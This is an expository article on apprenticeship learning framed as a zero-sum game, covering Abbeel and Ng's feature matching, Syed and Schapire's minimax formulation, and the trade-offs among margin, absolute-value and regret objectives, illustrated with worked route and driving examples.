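# Apprenticeship Learning as a Zero-Sum Game: Multiplicative Weights and Linear Programming

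## Learning from an expert when the reward is unknown

Apprenticeship learning, also called imitation learning or learning from demonstration, is a branch of machine learning in which an apprentice agent learns a task by watching an expert agent perform it. The apprentice sees the expert's behaviour but no score, and must still do about as well as the expert, or better, on the unknown true measure of success. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave the problem a precise mathematical form. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) recast it as a game between an apprentice that picks a way of behaving and an adversary that picks the measure of success.

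### Decisions, policies and values

The underlying model is the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard description of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions in an uncertain environment. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities θ(s, a, s′), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function R that assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. Syed's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (2010), uses a toy highway simulator in which a state lists the positions and speeds of all the cars, and the actions are to move left, move right, speed up or slow down.

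A policy π is a rule for acting. The basic kind is a stationary policy, which gives the probability of each action from the current state alone. If it puts all the probability on one action in every state, it is deterministic. The value of a policy is the total reward that it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the states the agent visits, and E denotes the average over the randomness in the starting state, the transitions and the policy. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and in general it is worth 1/(1 − γ).

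Finding the best policy when the reward is known is a well-studied problem. Value iteration starts with an estimate of each state's value and repeatedly replaces it with the state's reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state under the best action, until the estimates converge. Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. Apprenticeship algorithms use methods like value iteration as a subroutine to find the best policy for each candidate reward.

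### Why the reward is hard to write down

Someone has to specify the reward function R, and for many tasks nobody can do so with confidence. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Most drivers could list these goals, but a reward function also needs their relative weights. Abbeel and Ng knew how to drive but did not believe they could state those weights.

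Syed tried choosing rewards by hand for his driving simulator. He first gave +10 for each time step at high speed, +5 at medium speed, 0 at slow speed, and −100 for hitting another car. Under the optimal policy, the car drove fast and hit nothing, but it spent all its time off the road because he had attached no penalty to leaving it. When he added a reward of −50 for driving off-road, the car stayed on the highway at high speed and had a collision every two seconds on average. A third set of rewards slowed the car to medium speed and ended the collisions, but the car left the road again. The fourth set was the first that kept the car on the road without collisions, at medium speed. The simulator was small enough for Syed to check by hand that no faster speed was safe. He could not have checked this in a more complicated environment, and the second set of rewards would have made a real car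 crash.

The first of those failures occurred because Syed had left out a relevant factor, whereas in the next two he had the right factors but the wrong numbers. Abbeel and Ng's form of apprenticeship learning addresses wrong numbers. It takes the list of factors as given, so it does not detect when a designer has left one out, such as the edge of the road.

Many earlier systems copied the expert directly by training a classifier to map states to the expert's actions. Replaying a recorded path works for a robot arm that must trace a fixed curve, but not for highway driving, where the traffic is different every time. Abbeel and Ng argue for learning the reward instead, because it is usually the shortest and most transferable description of a task, so a learner that knows it can act sensibly in states the expert never visited.

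### Features and feature expectations

To make the list of factors precise, suppose that the designer can supply k features. A feature is a known numerical property of a state, such as whether the car is in the right lane or whether it has just hit something. Write φ(s) for the vector of all k features in state s. The central assumption is that the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

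The apprentice knows the features φ but not the reward weights w. Abbeel and Ng let each feature range from 0 to 1 and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1.

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features rules out no rewards if every state and action has its own feature, but the apprentice then has a huge number of weights to handle. A short list of features makes the assumption restrictive. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs from the best weighted sum by a small amount in each state, their guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest difference.

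Linearity pays off when one computes the value of a policy. Substituting the weighted sum into the definition of value gives

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ] = w·E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·μ(π)

The third equality holds because w is the same at every step and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The vector μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] contains the policy's feature expectations, one number per feature. Syed and Schapire call this term "somewhat misleading", since each entry is an expected discounted total and can be as large as 1/(1 − γ).

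For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the two features are "driving fast" and "in the right lane". A policy that always drives fast and never uses the right lane has feature expectations μ = (10, 0), and one that does the reverse has μ = (0, 10). Their values are 6 and 4 under weights (0.6, 0.4), but 4 and 6 under weights (0.4, 0.6). Feature expectations do not depend on the weights, so the apprentice can compute them for any of its own policies without knowing the true weights. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every possible w, even if they behave differently from moment to moment.

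The expert's feature expectations, μ_E, have to come from data. Suppose that the apprentice has m recorded trajectories, each of them the sequence of states that the expert passed through in one run. For each run it adds up the features it observes, discounting by γ at each step, and then it averages over the runs:

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

The hat marks an estimate, and sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state at step t of run i. The formula uses neither the expert's actions nor the reward. Real recordings stop after finitely many steps, but because of discounting, the missing steps would add little. With γ = 0.9, runs of 44 steps leave out less than 0.1 from a total that could reach 10. In their driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng computed the estimate from a single run of 1,200 samples, or two minutes of driving.

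### Matching the expert

Abbeel and Ng look for a policy whose feature expectations are close to μ_E. They allow mixed policies, in which the apprentice picks one policy at random from a list at the start of each run and follows it for the whole run. The feature expectations of a mixed policy are the average of those of the listed policies, weighted by their probabilities, so mixing lets the apprentice reach any point between the feature expectations of the policies it already has.

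The projection algorithm, the simpler of the two methods in their paper, treats each policy as a point μ(π) in k-dimensional space and the expert's μ_E as a target. It starts from the point of an arbitrary policy. The arrow from the current point to the target serves as a trial set of reward weights, and the subroutine finds the policy that is optimal for them. The algorithm then draws the line through the current point and the new policy's point, moves to the place on that line nearest the target, and repeats until the remaining distance is at most a chosen tolerance ε. A final optimization finds the mixture ψ of all the policies collected on the way that comes closest to the target. Since the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, and w has length at most 1,

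|V(ψ) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖μ(ψ) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

where π_E is the expert's policy. This holds for every allowed w, so the apprentice never needs to find out which one is true, and Abbeel and Ng do not claim that their method recovers it. But the absolute value on the left cuts both ways. As Syed and Schapire put it, the apprentice does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly".

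Abbeel and Ng tested matching in two experiments. The first used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, with rewards in a few regions and one feature per region. Their method approached the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because it had the transition probabilities and features that fit the true reward exactly, while the copying learner used neither.

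In the second experiment, one of the two authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice" (avoid collisions above all) and "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). The learned policies reproduced all five. On a scale where the lane features add up to 1, the collision feature was 0.117 for the nasty demonstration and 0.133 for the policy learned from it. For the nice style, the values were 0.0000 and 0.0001. There was no true reward to score against, so Abbeel and Ng judged the results by eye and by such comparisons. The nasty driver crashed on purpose, so copying the crashes was the right result. However, a clumsy driver who was trying to avoid other cars could produce the same feature totals, and an algorithm that matches totals would copy those crashes too.

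### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

Syed and Schapire wanted to keep the lower half of the guarantee and drop the upper half. They did this by treating the unknown reward weights as an opponent's move in a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses.

Rock-paper-scissors is the usual small example. One player chooses a row of the table below and the other chooses a column at the same time. The payoff is the entry where the row and column meet, which is 1 if the column player wins, 0 if the row player wins and 1/2 for a draw. The row player tries to minimize the payoff and the column player tries to maximize it.

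| | Column plays Paper | Column plays Rock | Column plays Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Paper** | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Row plays Rock** | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Row plays Scissors** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's rows or columns, from which the player draws a move. If the row player uses distribution p and the column player uses q, the expected payoff is pMq, where M is the payoff matrix.

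Now suppose the row player must announce its strategy first. If it can only announce a pure strategy, it loses. For example, the column player can answer Rock with Paper, and the payoff is 1. If the column player must announce a pure strategy first instead, the payoff is 0, so whichever player moves second wins. Freund and Schapire (1996) remark in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* that one would naturally expect some advantage to moving second to remain when the players may randomize.

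In rock-paper-scissors, going second gives no advantage when the first player can randomize. Suppose the row player announces that it will play each move with probability 1/3. The column player knows these probabilities but not which move will be drawn, and looks for a best response, a strategy that does as well as possible against the announced one. Every move gives the column player an expected payoff of exactly 1/2. Any other announcement is worse for the row player. For example, if it plays Rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, Paper gives the column player 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. Likewise, a column player that announces equal probabilities secures 1/2 whatever the row player does, so the payoff is 1/2 whoever goes first.

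Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that the same is true for every finite matrix M:

min_p max_q pMq = max_q min_p pMq = v*

This is the minimax theorem, and the common number v* is the value of the game. The row player commits first on the left side of the equation and the column player responds; on the right side, the order is reversed. The row player has a strategy that keeps the payoff at or below v* whatever the column player does. The column player has a strategy that guarantees a payoff of at least v*, called a maximin strategy because it maximizes the minimum payoff.

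Playing for such a guarantee is cautious. Against an opponent who always plays Scissors, choosing each move with equal probability only breaks even on average, while Rock would win every time. A player with reliable knowledge of the opponent can do better by using it, but risks being wrong.

The two orders of play are equivalent because pMq is linear in p when q is fixed, and linear in q when p is fixed. The value of a mixed policy, w·μ(ψ), is likewise linear in the reward weights w and, separately, in the probabilities with which ψ selects its policies.

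## Choosing a policy against the worst-case reward weights

Syed and Schapire used this double linearity to write apprenticeship learning as a matrix game. The apprentice picks a mixed policy ψ, an adversary picks the reward weights w, and the payoff to the apprentice is its own value minus the expert's. The value of the game is

v* = max_ψ min_w [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

Here the weights w must be nonnegative and sum to 1, whereas Abbeel and Ng allowed weights of either sign. Each feature may range from −1 to 1. Requiring nonnegative weights assumes known signs, meaning that the designer has oriented every feature so that more of it is never worse. To discourage crashes, for example, the designer supplies a feature that is higher when the car is touching nothing. Fixing the sum at 1 only sets the scale, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policies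 are better. Together, the two constraints make w a probability distribution over the features, so it can serve as a mixed strategy in a matrix game.

The adversary is only a planning device. The true weights are fixed, but they are among the weights the adversary can choose. A maximin policy ψ*, one that attains the game value v*, therefore satisfies V(ψ*) ≥ V(π_E) + v* whatever the true weights are.

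### The game matrix

The matrix G has one row for each feature and one column for each deterministic stationary policy. The entry in row i and column j is the margin by which policy π_j beats the expert on feature i:

G(i, j) = μ_i(π_j) − μ_E,i

The payoff is then wGψ, with the adversary as the row player. G has only k rows, but its number of columns is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four moves per cell, that number has 9,865 digits.

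Against a fixed policy, the adversary's best response is easy to find. The payoff is a weighted average of the margins on the separate features, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest entry. It equals the lowest entry when all the weight falls on that feature. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, accordingly state the objective without any weights:

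v* = max_ψ min_i [ μ_i(ψ) − μ_E,i ]

To score a policy, one compares its feature expectations with the expert's, one feature at a time, and keeps the worst margin.

A small example shows how the game plays out. A driver can commute by route A, B or C, and each route has the same feature values at every step. Written as (safety, speed), they are A = (0.9, 0.3), B = (0.3, 0.9) and C = (0.5, 0.5). With γ = 0.9, discounted totals are ten times as large. If the expert always takes C, the matrix of margins per step is:

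| | Apprentice takes A | Apprentice takes B | Apprentice takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All weight on safety** | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| **All weight on speed** | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the apprentice had to choose a single route, it would do best to copy the expert, since A and B each fall 0.2 short on one feature. Choosing A or B with equal probability gives (0.6, 0.6) on average, which beats the expert by 0.1 on both features. No mixture guarantees a larger margin over the expert, because if the adversary chooses w = (0.5, 0.5), the margin is 0.1 for A and B and 0 for C. Hence v* = 0.1 per step, or 1 in total when γ = 0.9.

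The adversary's best response to a fixed policy uses only one feature, but here it needs both. If it committed to safety alone, the apprentice would choose A and gain 0.4. The apprentice's guarantee also holds only on average over the random draw of its policy. If only speed matters, the apprentice trails the expert by 0.2 per step on days when it draws A and leads by 0.4 on days when it draws B.

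### Why the game value is never negative

A guarantee of V(π_E) + v* would be of little use if v* could be negative. Syed and Schapire's apprentice mixes deterministic policies, while the expert may act at random within a state, so the expert's policy need not be among the columns. They therefore could not prove that v* is nonnegative just by noting that the apprentice can copy the expert. Their proof avoids this problem in four steps.

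1. The matrix is finite, so by the minimax theorem the order of play doesn't matter, and v* = min_w max_ψ [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].
2. Inside the maximum, w is now fixed. The apprentice faces an ordinary MDP with a known reward, so some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, and that policy is one of the columns.
3. An optimal policy for w is worth at least as much as the expert's policy for the same w, so the maximum is at least 0.
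4. Step 3 holds for every w, so the minimum over w is also at least 0.

The policy in step 2 can change with w. In the route example, A beats the expert when safety has more than a third of the weight, and B beats the expert when safety has less than two thirds, so neither route beats the expert for every w. The minimax theorem guarantees that a single mixed policy does at least as well as the expert for every w.

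Syed, Bowling and Schapire give a shorter proof by letting the apprentice choose among all stationary policies, including those that randomize within a state. The expert's policy is then one of the options and has a margin of exactly 0 on every feature, so the maximum over all options is at least 0. Syed acknowledges in his thesis that he could have avoided the longer proof by allowing randomized policies, but the matrix would then have had uncountably many columns.

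The longer 2007 proof covers more experts. The 2008 proof assumes that the expert follows a stationary policy, so that the apprentice can follow it too, whereas the 2007 proof requires only that no expert can beat the optimal policy for a given reward. For example, if the state records only the current traffic, a driver who stays cautious for ten minutes after a near miss is not following a stationary policy. The 2007 proof still covers this driver, who can't beat the optimal policy.

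Syed's thesis can mislead a reader because it shifts and rescales the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, which turns a margin of zero into 1/2. His theorem states that the rescaled game value is nonnegative, but this is true of any matrix with such entries. The reasoning in his proof supports the useful lower bound of 1/2.

### When the premises fail

Neither proof requires the expert to be skilled, so both hold even if the expert is a driver who deliberately hits other cars. They do require that the listed features account for the reward and that the apprentice could in principle do whatever the expert did.

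Suppose first that the reward depends on something outside the features. The game value stays nonnegative, since one computes it from the listed features alone, but it no longer bounds the true difference in value. As in Abbeel and Ng's analysis, the damage grows with the largest gap in any state between the true reward and the best weighted sum, which Syed and Schapire write as ε_R. A gap of ε_R at every step adds up to at most ε_R/(1 − γ) for one policy. The guarantee compares two policies, so it weakens to

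V(ψ*) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − 2ε_R/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, an error of only 0.01 per state can lower the apprentice's value relative to the expert's by 0.2. In the route example, suppose that A and B charge a toll worth 0.3 per step and that the designer forgot about tolls. The calculation still gives v* = 0.1, but the apprentice now earns 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 per step, while the expert on toll-free route C earns 0.5. This loss is within the bound, which for ε_R = 0.3 guarantees only that the apprentice will trail by at most 0.5 per step.

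A different failure occurs when the expert has information that the apprentice lacks. Suppose one of two roads is jammed every morning, each with probability 1/2, and the expert hears a traffic report before setting out. The single feature is 1 when traffic is moving and 0 when it is jammed. The expert takes the clear road and scores 1 per step. The apprentice does not hear the report, so all of its policies score 0.5 on average, and v* = −0.5. The 2008 proof fails because the apprentice cannot follow the rule "take the clear road". The 2007 proof fails at step 3 because the best policy available to the apprentice is worse than the expert's. The same failure can occur if the expert's demonstrations come from another environment, such as an emptier highway.

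A clearly negative game value is therefore a useful warning that the apprentice can't reach the expert's totals or that the estimate of those totals is inaccurate. It can't occur if the model is right and μ_E is exact. A positive value doesn't show that the model and the estimate are right, as the forgotten toll illustrates.

### Margin, absolute value and regret

Maximizing the worst-case margin over the expert is one of several ways to plan for unknown reward weights. Syed and Schapire also treat the case with no demonstrations, where the apprentice maximizes its own worst-case value, max_ψ min_w w·μ(ψ). This is the original problem with μ_E set to zero. The result is a lower bound on the apprentice's own value rather than on its margin over an expert.

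Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer to measure regret. The regret of a policy under weights w is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for those same weights:

regret(ψ, w) = max_ψ′ w·μ(ψ′) − w·μ(ψ)

The apprentice chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. If that maximum is δ, no other policy can beat the apprentice's by more than δ, whatever the true reward.

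Regan and Boutilier allow general sets of possible rewards, so finding the largest regret requires a slow optimization with an integer variable for every state-action pair. The problem is much easier when the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. For a fixed policy, regret is a maximum of linear functions of w minus another linear function, so it is convex in w and reaches its largest value when all the weight is on one feature. The largest regret is therefore the largest gap u_i − μ_i(ψ), where u_i is the highest total of feature i that any policy can reach. Solving an ordinary MDP with feature i as the reward gives u_i.

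All three aims thus take the same form,

max_ψ min_i [ μ_i(ψ) − b_i ]

and differ only in the reference point b. It is the expert's feature expectations for the margin, zero for the absolute value, and the vector of best achievable totals u for regret. The best policy has a worst margin of at least 0 when the reference is an expert whom the apprentice could copy. It can never have one above 0 when the reference is u.

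The expert's effect is easier to see if the commuter takes A three days out of four and C on the fourth, instead of always taking C. This expert averages (0.8, 0.35), which adds up to 1.15. The apprentice can choose any mixture of the routes, but no mixture has safety and speed adding up to more than 1.2. The apprentice can therefore gain at most 0.05 over the expert across the two features, so the largest worst margin is 0.025. Taking A with probability 7/8 and B with probability 1/8 achieves this, with an average of (0.825, 0.375). The absolute aim maximizes the smaller of the two totals regardless of the expert, which gives (0.6, 0.6). Regret leads to the same policy as the absolute aim, because the best achievable total is 0.9 for both features.

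| Policy | (Safety, speed) | Worst margin over the expert | Worst absolute value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for margin | (0.825, 0.375) | 0.025 | 0.375 | 0.525 |
| Best for absolute value and for regret | (0.6, 0.6) | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Expert | (0.8, 0.35) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The policy at (0.6, 0.6) does worse than the expert whenever safety has more than 5/9 of the weight. If the expert had a good reason to give up so much speed, an apprentice that ignores the demonstrations makes no use of it. The margin aim keeps the expert's trade-off without having to infer the weights behind it, but it does so even if the expert had no good reason for that trade-off. If only speed matters, the apprentice that follows the expert earns 0.375 per step, while the one that ignores the expert earns 0.6.

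Syed and Schapire's driving simulator shows the same effect. Their features reward speed, avoiding contact with other cars and staying on the road. Without an expert, their algorithm found a policy that drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. When it had demonstrations from an expert who always drove at top speed, the learned policy also drove at top speed and had 0.5 collisions per second. Syed explains that any slower policy would have earned less reward than this expert if all the weight had been on speed.

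The policy learned without an expert is optimal for the worst case, but it is not the only optimal policy. In the driving simulator, the collision and off-road features are at most 1/2 per step, while the speed feature is 1/2 even for the slowest car. Driving slowly without collisions therefore has the same worst case as driving at medium speed without collisions, so the two are equally good under the absolute aim.

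*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the aims disagree more sharply. The expert chooses between two routes and takes the top one, which is worth 100 under the first feature and 70 under the second. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. Under the margin aim, the apprentice also takes the top route, since any chance of taking the bottom one would make it do worse than the expert under the first feature. Under the absolute aim, it takes the bottom route, whose worst case is 90 instead of 70. To minimize worst-case regret, an aim the paper does not consider, the apprentice takes the bottom route with probability 2/3. It then falls short of the best possible value by at most 6.7, compared with 20 for the top route alone and 10 for the bottom route alone.

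Huang and colleagues choose the absolute aim but still use the expert's policy, which they assume is within a tolerance ε of optimal for the true reward. They discard any weights for which this is false. In the example they set ε = 25, which rules nothing out. Setting ε = 0 would leave only weights that put at least 2/3 on the first feature, and for all of those the top route is at least as good as the bottom one. Trusting the expert more, by setting a smaller ε, therefore brings their choice closer to the expert's.

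Huang and colleagues' method learns about the weights, so its results can also be applied in a new environment with the same features, where the expert's old totals would not be a useful reference point. But the method assumes that the expert is no worse than ε allows. If the expert is worse, the method may discard the true weights, and its guarantee would then not cover them. Syed and Schapire's guarantee holds for an expert of any quality, though a policy that beats a bad expert may still be poor.

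### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

The main objection to planning for the worst-case reward weights is that it produces overly cautious behavior when the true weights are not the worst case. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of a robot that won't cross an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava. They criticize several methods on these grounds, including LPAL, the linear-programming algorithm of Syed and colleagues that solves the margin game. Their alternative balances average performance against performance in bad cases, and it needs a probability distribution over rewards.

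Regan and Boutilier object that the absolute aim makes the apprentice guard against rewards under which every policy does badly, even though this achieves little. Suppose that heavy traffic halves the speed on all three routes, so that A = (0.9, 0.15) and B = (0.3, 0.45). Before the slowdown, the absolute aim divided the apprentice's trips equally between A and B. Speed is now the scarcer feature, so the apprentice takes B, the dangerous route, five times out of six, for an average of (0.4, 0.4), only because traffic is slow everywhere. Minimizing the largest regret moves it the other way, to A two times out of three and an average of (0.7, 0.25), because taking the slower route now loses less speed. Halving the scale on which speed is measured would change the numbers in the same way, so the choice of units can change the policy too.

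The objection is weaker against the margin aim. Brown and colleagues give a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway as an example of excessive caution. If the expert merges, and progress toward the destination is one of the features, a car that never merges does worse than the expert on that feature. Its worst margin is negative, so it cannot be a maximin policy. The fast driver in the simulator shows the opposite danger, because there the apprentice kept hitting cars as a safeguard in case only speed mattered.

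Brown and colleagues also tested LPAL on a small grid with white and red cells of unknown cost, after one demonstration that stayed on the white cells. LPAL's policy avoided the red cells, but it moved so randomly that it did not always reach the exit quickly. They attribute this to LPAL's goal of matching the demonstrator's feature totals exactly. But an apprentice given the signs of the weights doesn't have to match those totals, so the test is weak evidence about caution itself.

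The usual defence of worst-case planning is that it assumes no distribution over the weights. Syed and Schapire say only that planning for the worst is appropriate because the weights are unknown. That reason is insufficient, because unknown weights need not be the worst possible ones. Huang and colleagues give a better argument in comparing their method with one that plans from an estimated distribution over rewards. They consider their own "arguably more robust" because it doesn't need the estimate. A designer with no sound basis for a distribution has to make one up, and any guarantee about average performance then depends on that made-up distribution.

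However, worst-case planning still involves distributions. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) describes one way to find a robust policy, which is to find the least favourable distribution over the possible problems and then the policy with the best average under it. The margin game has the same structure. Since value is linear in w, a policy's average value under a distribution over weights depends only on the mean weights. With the expert on route C, the adversary's optimal weights are (0.5, 0.5), so the maximin policy is also optimal for anyone whose beliefs average out to equal weights. Under those beliefs, A alone, B alone and the mixture are all worth 0.6. The only reason to prefer the mixture is the worst-case one, that it is still worth 0.6 if those beliefs are wrong.

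A designer who knows something about the weights, but not enough to write down a distribution, can restrict the adversary with linear inequalities on w, which Huang and colleagues allow. Suppose the commuter is sure that safety matters at least twice as much as speed, so safety has at least 2/3 of the weight. Of the weights the adversary can still choose, the least favorable to route A are (2/3, 1/3), and A's margin over the expert on C is then (2/3)(0.4) − (1/3)(0.2) = 0.2. The apprentice now takes A every day, and its guaranteed margin has doubled.

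## How knowing the signs of the weights lets the apprentice exceed the expert

Known signs restrict the adversary in the same way as the commuter's belief about safety, with one inequality, wᵢ ≥ 0, for each feature. As Syed explains in his thesis, the designer is then assuming that if state s scores at least as high as state s′ on every feature, R(s) ≥ R(s′), whatever the true weights are. This assumption is stricter than positive correlation with reward, which is how he describes it. Speed may be correlated with reward only because drivers speed up on empty roads, whereas a nonnegative weight on speed means that going faster, with all other features fixed, never lowers the reward.

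The inequalities specify the sign of each weight but not its size. There are 2ᵏ possible combinations of signs for k features, and the designer chooses one, so with ten features the inequalities rule out 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, estimate reward weights by asking a person to choose between pairs of hypothetical outcomes. Each answer removes the weight vectors that contradict it. By default they start from nonnegative weights only, which assumes that larger values of every variable are better. If some weights may be negative, they advise starting from the range −1 to 1. Asking whether someone would prefer more of feature i, with everything else equal, would similarly settle the sign of wᵢ, so k such questions would supply all the signs. The game does not require the person to say how much speed would make up for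 a given loss of safety, which is harder.

### When the game value is positive

The game value v* is positive exactly when some policy, possibly a mixed one, beats the expert on every feature. This is because v* is the largest minimum margin over the expert, taken across features, that any policy can achieve. When v* is positive, the maximin policy beats the expert on every feature.

The gain then holds for every allowed reward. Since the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1,

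w·(μ(ψ*) − μ_E) = Σᵢ wᵢ (μ_i(ψ*) − μ_E,i) ≥ Σᵢ wᵢ v* = v*

The middle inequality depends on the signs of the weights, because multiplying a margin by a negative weight would reverse it. For instance, when the expert takes route C, an equal mixture of A and B gains 0.1 per step however the commuter weighs safety and speed.

By the minimax theorem, the game value is the same if the adversary chooses the weights w first. The apprentice then plays the best policy for w, and its margin over the expert equals the expert's regret. The adversary chooses w to minimize this margin, so the game value is the expert's smallest regret under any weights the adversary can choose. On route C, the expert's regret is 0.4 if only safety matters and 0.1 if safety and speed matter equally. No other weights bring it below 0.1, so the game value is 0.1.

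So v* is positive only if the expert's behavior is suboptimal under every allowed reward. One commuter may always take A because she cares only about safety, while another may care only about speed and take A by mistake. Their demonstrations are identical, and v* = 0 for both because A is the best route under some allowed weights, so knowing the signs does not let the apprentice correct the second commuter's mistake.

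### An expert who is already best on one feature

No policy can beat the expert on a feature where the expert already has the highest achievable total. If u_i is that highest total, as before, then

v* ≤ min_i [ u_i − μ_E,i ]

The smallest gap limits the guaranteed gain, however large the other gaps are. Suppose a fourth route, D = (0.9, 0.1), is as safe as A but much slower, and the expert always takes D. The apprentice could take A and go three times as fast with no loss of safety. But A's margin on safety is 0, so v* = 0. Taking D every day also has a worst margin of 0, so the game value does not favor A over D.

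If the expert takes C one day in ten and D otherwise, the expert's average becomes (0.86, 0.14). Route A now beats it by 0.04 on safety and 0.16 on speed, so v* = 0.04. An occasional lapse in safety therefore makes the game value positive, which a large, constant loss of speed does not do.

Knowing the signs of the weights helps only when the apprentice can raise all the features together, so some sets of features rule out a positive game value. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, each feature marked one of 64 regions, and the agent was always in exactly one of them. The feature totals of any policy therefore add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the apprentice's margins over the expert sum to zero and cannot all be positive. A maximin policy there has to match the expert exactly, even if the designer knows that no region has a negative weight.

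### Beating the average and beating each run

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) bases a learning method on the same comparison, applied to single runs. Its features are costs, so lower is better. If one simulated lunar landing ends closer to the pad than another and involves less rotation, it is better for any nonnegative weights on those two costs. The method penalizes a learned run for each cost on which it fails to beat a demonstration by a chosen margin.

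One objection is that an apprentice that beats the expert only on average may still behave unacceptably on particular occasions. In the route example, suppose the commuter only needs safety to be at least 0.4. Route C, at 0.5, always meets this standard. The mixture of A and B averages 0.6, but it fails whenever the apprentice draws B, whose safety is 0.3. The sign of safety is right, since more safety never makes this commuter worse off. The guarantee fails because the reward is not linear in safety. The designer could fix this by replacing safety with a feature that is 1 when the route meets the standard and 0 otherwise. The expert, who takes C, would then already have the highest possible value of that feature, so v* would be 0.

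Comparing individual runs avoids this problem, because the result holds for any reward, linear or not, that never falls when a run's costs fall. This is also a harder test to pass. Shah and colleagues measured how often learned runs beat demonstrations on every cost, relative to how often one demonstration beat another. On a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, their method scored 2.64, while T-REX, which estimates a reward function from ranked demonstrations and then optimizes it, scored 0.04. T-REX kept the pole upright but moved sideways much more than the demonstrators did. An agent that optimizes an estimated reward can neglect a feature with a low estimated weight, and requiring it to do well on every feature prevents this.

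The comparison favors their method, which trains on a closely related measure. A high rate of dominance doesn't ensure a high score either. GAIL, which trains a policy to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator, had a rate of 6.40 on a simulated one-legged robot, but its average true score was 601, against 858 for the demonstrations. The rate counts how often a run wins, not by how much, and the true score need not be a weighted sum of the listed costs.

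### What happens without the signs

Syed and Schapire show that their framework can also express Abbeel and Ng's rewards, whose weights may have either sign. They replace the features (φ₁, …, φ_k) with

(φ₁, …, φ_k, −φ₁, …, −φ_k, 0)

A negative weight on a feature becomes a positive weight on its negated copy, and the constant zero feature takes any leftover weight. For example, weights of 0.6 on safety and −0.3 on speed become 0.6 on safety, 0.3 on "minus speed" and 0.1 on the constant. The constant is convenient but unnecessary here, since adding 0.05 to both speed and "minus speed" would use the same 0.1 and cancel out.

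The longer list can express every reward that the original could, but the apprentice can no longer gain a guaranteed margin. Write dᵢ for its margin on feature i. Its margin on the negated copy is −dᵢ, and the lower of the two is −|dᵢ|. The objective becomes

max_ψ min_i ( −|dᵢ| ) = − min_ψ max_i | μ_i(ψ) − μ_E,i |

This worst-case margin is never above zero, and it equals zero only when the apprentice matches the expert on every feature. If the apprentice can do whatever the expert did, then v* = 0 and every maximin policy matches the expert's feature expectations. Maximizing the worst-case margin now means minimizing the largest difference from the expert on any single feature, which is the distance in the max norm.

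Abbeel and Ng measured the straight-line distance instead. Both distances are zero when the match is exact, but they can differ a great deal when it is approximate. If the apprentice is off by 0.1 on each of 100 features, the straight-line distance is 1, while the largest difference on any feature is 0.1. For weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the difference in value is also at most 0.1, so the largest difference gives the tighter bound.

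In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) treat apprenticeship learning as minimizing a distance from the expert, and they show that the choice of distance determines which weights the adversary may use. The largest-coordinate distance allows any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, and the straight-line distance allows any weight vector of length at most 1. They classify MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning), Syed and Schapire's algorithm for the game, as a method for minimizing the largest-coordinate distance. That is correct when the list includes the negated copies. With known signs and no copies, the objective isn't a distance, because exceeding the expert counts in the apprentice's favor.

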